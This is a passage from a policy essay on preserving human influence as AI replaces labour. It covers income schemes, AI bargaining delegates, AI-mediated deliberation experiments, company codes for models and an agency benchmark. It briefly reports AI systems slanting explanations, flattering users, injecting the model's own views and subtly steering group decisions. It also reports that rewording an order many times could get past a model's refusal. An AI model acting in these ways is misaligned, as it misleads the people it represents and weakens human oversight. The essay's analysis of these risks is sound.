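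Another advantage of shares held directly by individuals is that the American constitution requires the government to compensate people if it takes their property, which it didn't have to do for Nestor's pension. Voting shares could also give people leverage over the companies that supplied the government with its revenue and software. One person's vote would count for almost nothing, so owners would have to organise. The Norwegian case suggests they might be reluctant to vote against their own dividends.

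Voting shares with constitutional protection therefore look like the best of these schemes for preserving people's influence, while a basic income looks like the quickest way to replace lost wages. A country could use both. It would have a better chance of securing the constitutional protection while most voters still had jobs.

### Countries that own little AI

Sanders's bill would pay people in the United States, and OpenAI's proposals also focus mostly on that country, although its paper says that solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder reported. A clerk in Manila who processes claims for an American insurer could lose her job to the same AI as a clerk in Ohio and receive nothing from either scheme. Her government may be unable to help much. Only 52% of the world's people have any form of social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic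 cites.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI where customers use it rather than where companies host it. The Philippines could then tax a local bank's use of an American model, but it still couldn't tax an American insurer that had stopped hiring in Manila, because the insurer would be using AI in the United States.

Countries that tax foreign technology companies also risk retaliation. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A poorer country would find such pressure harder to resist.

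A government could buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway does, but the countries with the most to lose often have little money to invest. Even rich countries have started small. Britain's new public fund for AI start-ups has £500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, or about £7 for each resident.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to share their profits widely if these ever reached an extreme level, such as 1% of the world's output. Companies might agree while such profits seem unlikely. But if the profits arrived, the companies' home governments would have strong reasons to claim the money first.

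That would leave many people relying on foreign aid, which is less secure than a payment from their own government. In 2025, the United States closed its main aid agency and cancelled most of its programmes. People abroad who had relied on it for food or HIV medicine couldn't vote against the decision.

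## Can new institutions and AI representatives keep people in charge?

Rules that keep people in jobs cost more as AI improves, and public payments make people depend on whoever pays them. Another approach is to let AI do the work and give people better ways to steer it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting, and AI delegates, which argue, bargain or decide on behalf of a particular person or group. A clerk with little spare time and no legal training can't keep up with a property developer's planning software, but her own AI system might.

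### How an AI delegate would work

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Seb Krier, makes one of the most detailed proposals. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and its neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining with thousands of neighbours is far too expensive, so governments write general rules instead. Krier thinks AI could make the bargaining almost free.

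A delegate might work like this:

1. It interviews its user and writes a profile of what she wants. She might put up with loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.
2. She sets limits, such as never agreeing to night-time noise without asking her.
3. It trades offers with other delegates, and teams up with those whose users want the same thing.
4. It tells her what it agreed to and what it gave up.
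5. She can correct the profile, overrule the delegate, or move to another supplier.

### A warehouse and 5,000 residents

Suppose a company wants to build a warehouse in a district of 5,000 residents and would pay up to $20 million for permission. The lorries would mildly annoy 4,900 residents, who would each accept $1,000 in compensation. The other 100 live beside the access road and would each need $10,000.

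Today, perhaps thirty people would speak at a planning meeting. With AI delegates, all 5,000 could take part. The delegates might discover that people living by the road mostly mind the lorries at night, which the company could stop cheaply. Delegates would probably help most by searching for better plans like this.

If the company won't change its plan, the two sides have to agree on a price. Krier suggests that residents form a bargaining club. Each resident privately states the least they would accept, and software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The result depends on the club's rules.

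| Rule | What the company would pay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone must agree, and everyone gets the same price** | $50 million | The company gives up |
| **A majority decides, and everyone gets the same price** | $5 million | The company builds, and roadside residents get a tenth of what they need |
| **Each resident gets the minimum they stated** | $5.9 million, if everyone is honest | Every delegate has a reason to exaggerate |

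Krier argues that residents wouldn't gain by exaggerating the price they need, because doing so could make the deal fail and everyone gets the same price anyway. That is roughly right if a majority decides, since one resident can hardly change the price. But if everyone must agree, the highest demand sets the price. Krier would tax people in proportion to the price they name, but this would also penalise a roadside resident who really needs $10,000.

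Making bargaining faster and cheaper doesn't solve this problem. In 1990, the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that when each member of a large group can veto a project, and only that member knows what it is worth to them, the chance of a deal can fall towards zero even if negotiating takes no time or money.

The residents' bargaining power also depends on the company needing their permission. If the law already let the company build, the residents would have to pay it not to. Krier accepts that a society must choose these starting rights politically, and that poor people may sell theirs cheaply because they need the money. A delegate can therefore help people use the influence they have but can't replace influence they have lost. Krier also concedes that no outside authority can make a government keep its side of a bargain, though he hopes public records and automated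 audits would make cheating more embarrassing.

### Whose side is the delegate on?

A supplier of AI delegates could slant thousands of them at once. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an audit of a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion favoured the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this to one part of the instructions X had given the model. Krier expects users to abandon disloyal delegates, but users could do that only if they noticed the disloyalty.

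Delegates would also differ in quality. The company's delegate might use a thousand times as much computing power on the warehouse as a resident's free one. Krier suggests public vouchers for delegates, and compares them to public defenders. Like public defenders, vouchers would guarantee people representation, but it might not be as good as the other side can afford.

A loyal AI delegate could still flatter its user. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts AI that repeats a person's stated preferences with AI that judges what would serve her interests, and links the choice to models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose a resident opposes any warehouse, but her son needs a job at one. Her delegate flatters her if it never mentions the job, but takes the decision away from her if it accepts the warehouse on her behalf. It could avoid both problems by telling her about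 the job and letting her decide, but it can't do that for hundreds of decisions a week.

She may then start approving whatever it recommends. David Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects politicians to do the same, gradually becoming "passthroughs" for AI advice. Voters might be pleased at first, because such politicians would be more effective.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public trial of a website where AI delegates debate on their users' behalf. A delegate interviews its user, stores what it learns, and joins debates when she is away. It writes an opinion for her, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements from all the delegates. The website combines these rankings to choose the winning statement. It also emails her every week about something her delegate did.

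By May 2026 the site had 159 AI delegates and 2,404 opinions. Opinions written without a fresh interview on the topic were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those written after one (0.649), although the comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Having more information about the user didn't make an opinion more distinctive, which suggests that the delegates were partly giving the model's own view.

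Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but more likely many never looked. When users corrected their profiles, the delegate's earlier opinions in other debates did not change.

### Can AI help people deliberate?

People could instead do the arguing themselves and use AI as a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this on 5,734 people in Britain with a system called the Habermas Machine. In small groups, usually of five, each member wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predicted rankings as votes to choose a statement, the members criticised it, and the system wrote a new version.

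Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, but it didn't rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. The revised statements gave minority views slightly more weight than their share of the group. Groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator at all. If so, AI's main advantage would be that it is fast and cheap.

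Later experiments used AI in live discussions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hiring decision. Each member had some private information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. In some groups, an AI facilitator, which was not given the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. These groups chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without a facilitator.

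*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from two studies with 879 people. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real donations among three charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, which was already so high that it had little room to improve, but they did change where the money went. One facilitator lowered the share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and transcripts suggest that facilitators sometimes gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Many participants said that the AI made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before.

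AI facilitation therefore looks more useful for pooling facts than for settling what people value, and participants can't reliably tell when it is steering them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites critics who think designing a system to maximise agreement can conflict with the purpose of deliberation. It concludes that people must be able to trace and challenge how the system represents them. AI may also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI facilitated, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

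### Assemblies, forecasts and direct votes

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. According to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, there have been more than 1,000 such assemblies and similar processes. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly can work even if its members don't have jobs, but it needs a government willing to listen to its recommendations.

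*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a three-way trade-off between including many people, treating them equally and letting them think carefully. Referendums include many people at the expense of careful thought, and assemblies do the reverse. An AI mediator could in principle read thousands of opinions, though the experiments used groups of about five. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such tools.

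Forecasting tools could help people predict the effects of a decision. In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on what will happen if a council adopts a policy, and get their money back if it doesn't. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment falls next year. If it trades at 40 cents when conditional on the council cutting the early bus, and at 60 cents when conditional on the council keeping it, traders think unemployment is less likely to fall if the bus is cut. The cut may not be the cause, since a council might cut the bus only when the local economy is already failing. People also have to choose what to forecast, and a market on the council's budget wouldn't measure the harm to passengers. Duvenaud thinks that societies need better forecasting and coordination before people lose their leverage, because afterwards governments will have less reason to adopt them.

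Krier imagines AI delegates that vote continuously on their users' behalf, so that policy follows opinion closely. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such direct control would also leave the state more exposed to manipulation of those opinions. Opinion can move quickly. After a representative sample of 200 British people held a few online discussions using the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the AI caused this shift. But if policy followed every change in majority opinion, a biased mediator could change the law in a week. Requiring two votes several months apart would give people time to reconsider, though it wouldn't protect them from years of slow persuasion.

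### Rules for the AI itself

Developers can also train AI systems to protect human influence. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power fairly and openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account. The constitution also warns against less obvious damage to the structures that let people debate and govern themselves.

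Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced views and encourage users to think independently instead of relying on it, because Claude talks to so many people that even a slight nudge could affect a whole society. However, Anthropic considers it more important that Claude doesn't deceive or manipulate people. Claude must also weigh users' independence against the benefits of helping them, so someone who just wants a letter written will usually get one. These principles also don't prevent an insurer from using Claude to replace its claims staff.

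Microsoft's draft code for its own models puts more emphasis on control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This fits the company's earlier promise, reported in Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, to build AI that is subordinate and controllable. Microsoft hasn't used the draft in training yet, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

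The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. Anthropic also gives top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, so Claude may refuse an order but shouldn't resist being shut down or retrained. This limits the danger from a model with bad values, but it also means the developer could retrain Claude to stop refusing.

### Who decides what is illegitimate?

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of ten officials, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

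1 − 0.8¹⁰

or about 89%. Since copies of one AI model tend to decide alike, the model would need to refuse about nine times in ten to give the same protection. A well-trained model might do much better. But a plotter could reword the order 100 times and give each version to a fresh copy that knew nothing of the earlier attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. A human official would remember the first attempt and could warn colleagues.

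Refusing an order is harder when people disagree about what the law requires. Suppose two candidates both claim to have won a presidential election, and each orders the benefits agency to obey only them. Officials could wait for a court, consult one another, or side with different candidates. An AI system running the agency would have to obey one candidate or continue under the old rules, and any of these choices could affect who won. Claude also usually can't verify who is giving it instructions.

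In practice, the developer would already have settled much of this through training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is too early for Anthropic to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly. He is probably right, but a document offers little protection against a company that can easily amend it. Anthropic also trains some specialised models that the constitution doesn't fully cover.

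A legislature could itself write the rules for government AI, require public notice of any change, and have courts settle disputes. Agencies could use models from several developers, so that no single company could decide what all the models refuse. These measures would make a model's refusals a useful extra check, but the model could replace human officials only if the legislature and courts stayed independent of the person giving the orders.

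### Testing whether AI supports people

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, tests whether AI assistants support people's agency, their ability to make and act on their own choices. It measures whether a model asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating users' values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and keeps social boundaries. AI models generate the test questions and grade the answers. The assistants' support for agency was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a model with a high average score can still have a serious weakness.

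*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's views change after talking to a chatbot and after taking part in a deliberative poll, in which citizens learn about an issue and then discuss it with one another. Conversations with six AI models moved people's views by about 1 point on average on a 10-point scale, and the shifts tended to resemble those in the polls. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and there was no evidence that the chatbots did.

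Such tests can show whether a chatbot flatters or misleads, but like the study of Claude conversations, they can't measure whether an employer or government still needs people. A model could get full marks on *HumanAgencyBench* while doing the work of every clerk in the insurance office.

### Aligning whole systems

Kulveit and colleagues call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping whole systems of people, institutions and AI in line with human values. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a convincing picture of what success would look like.

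Jarrett and colleagues, in a 2025 paper discussed by Low and colleagues, propose that an AI delegate represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same decision it would have reached with that person taking part. Engineers can test this, but in a district of 5,000, one delegate could misrepresent its user badly without changing the result, so the standard needs a separate check on what each delegate says. The standard also doesn't cover people whose views would have changed during the discussion, unless the delegate can predict the change.

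In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman and colleagues set a broader goal of aligning AI systems and the institutions that use them at the same time. They argue that lists of preferences capture too little of what people care about, and want richer models that distinguish lasting values from passing wishes. They suggest using these models in negotiation, markets and regulation, but this is mostly a plan for future research.

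So far there are only AI mediators for groups of three to five people, an experimental website for delegates, tests for chatbots, and company rules for particular models. These help people work out what they want and say it more clearly. None has been shown to make an institution act on those wishes once the institution no longer needs the people who hold them. A council could begin to test this by letting delegates or an assembly overrule its AI system on a real budget, then checking whether the council still accepts their decisions when they cost it money.
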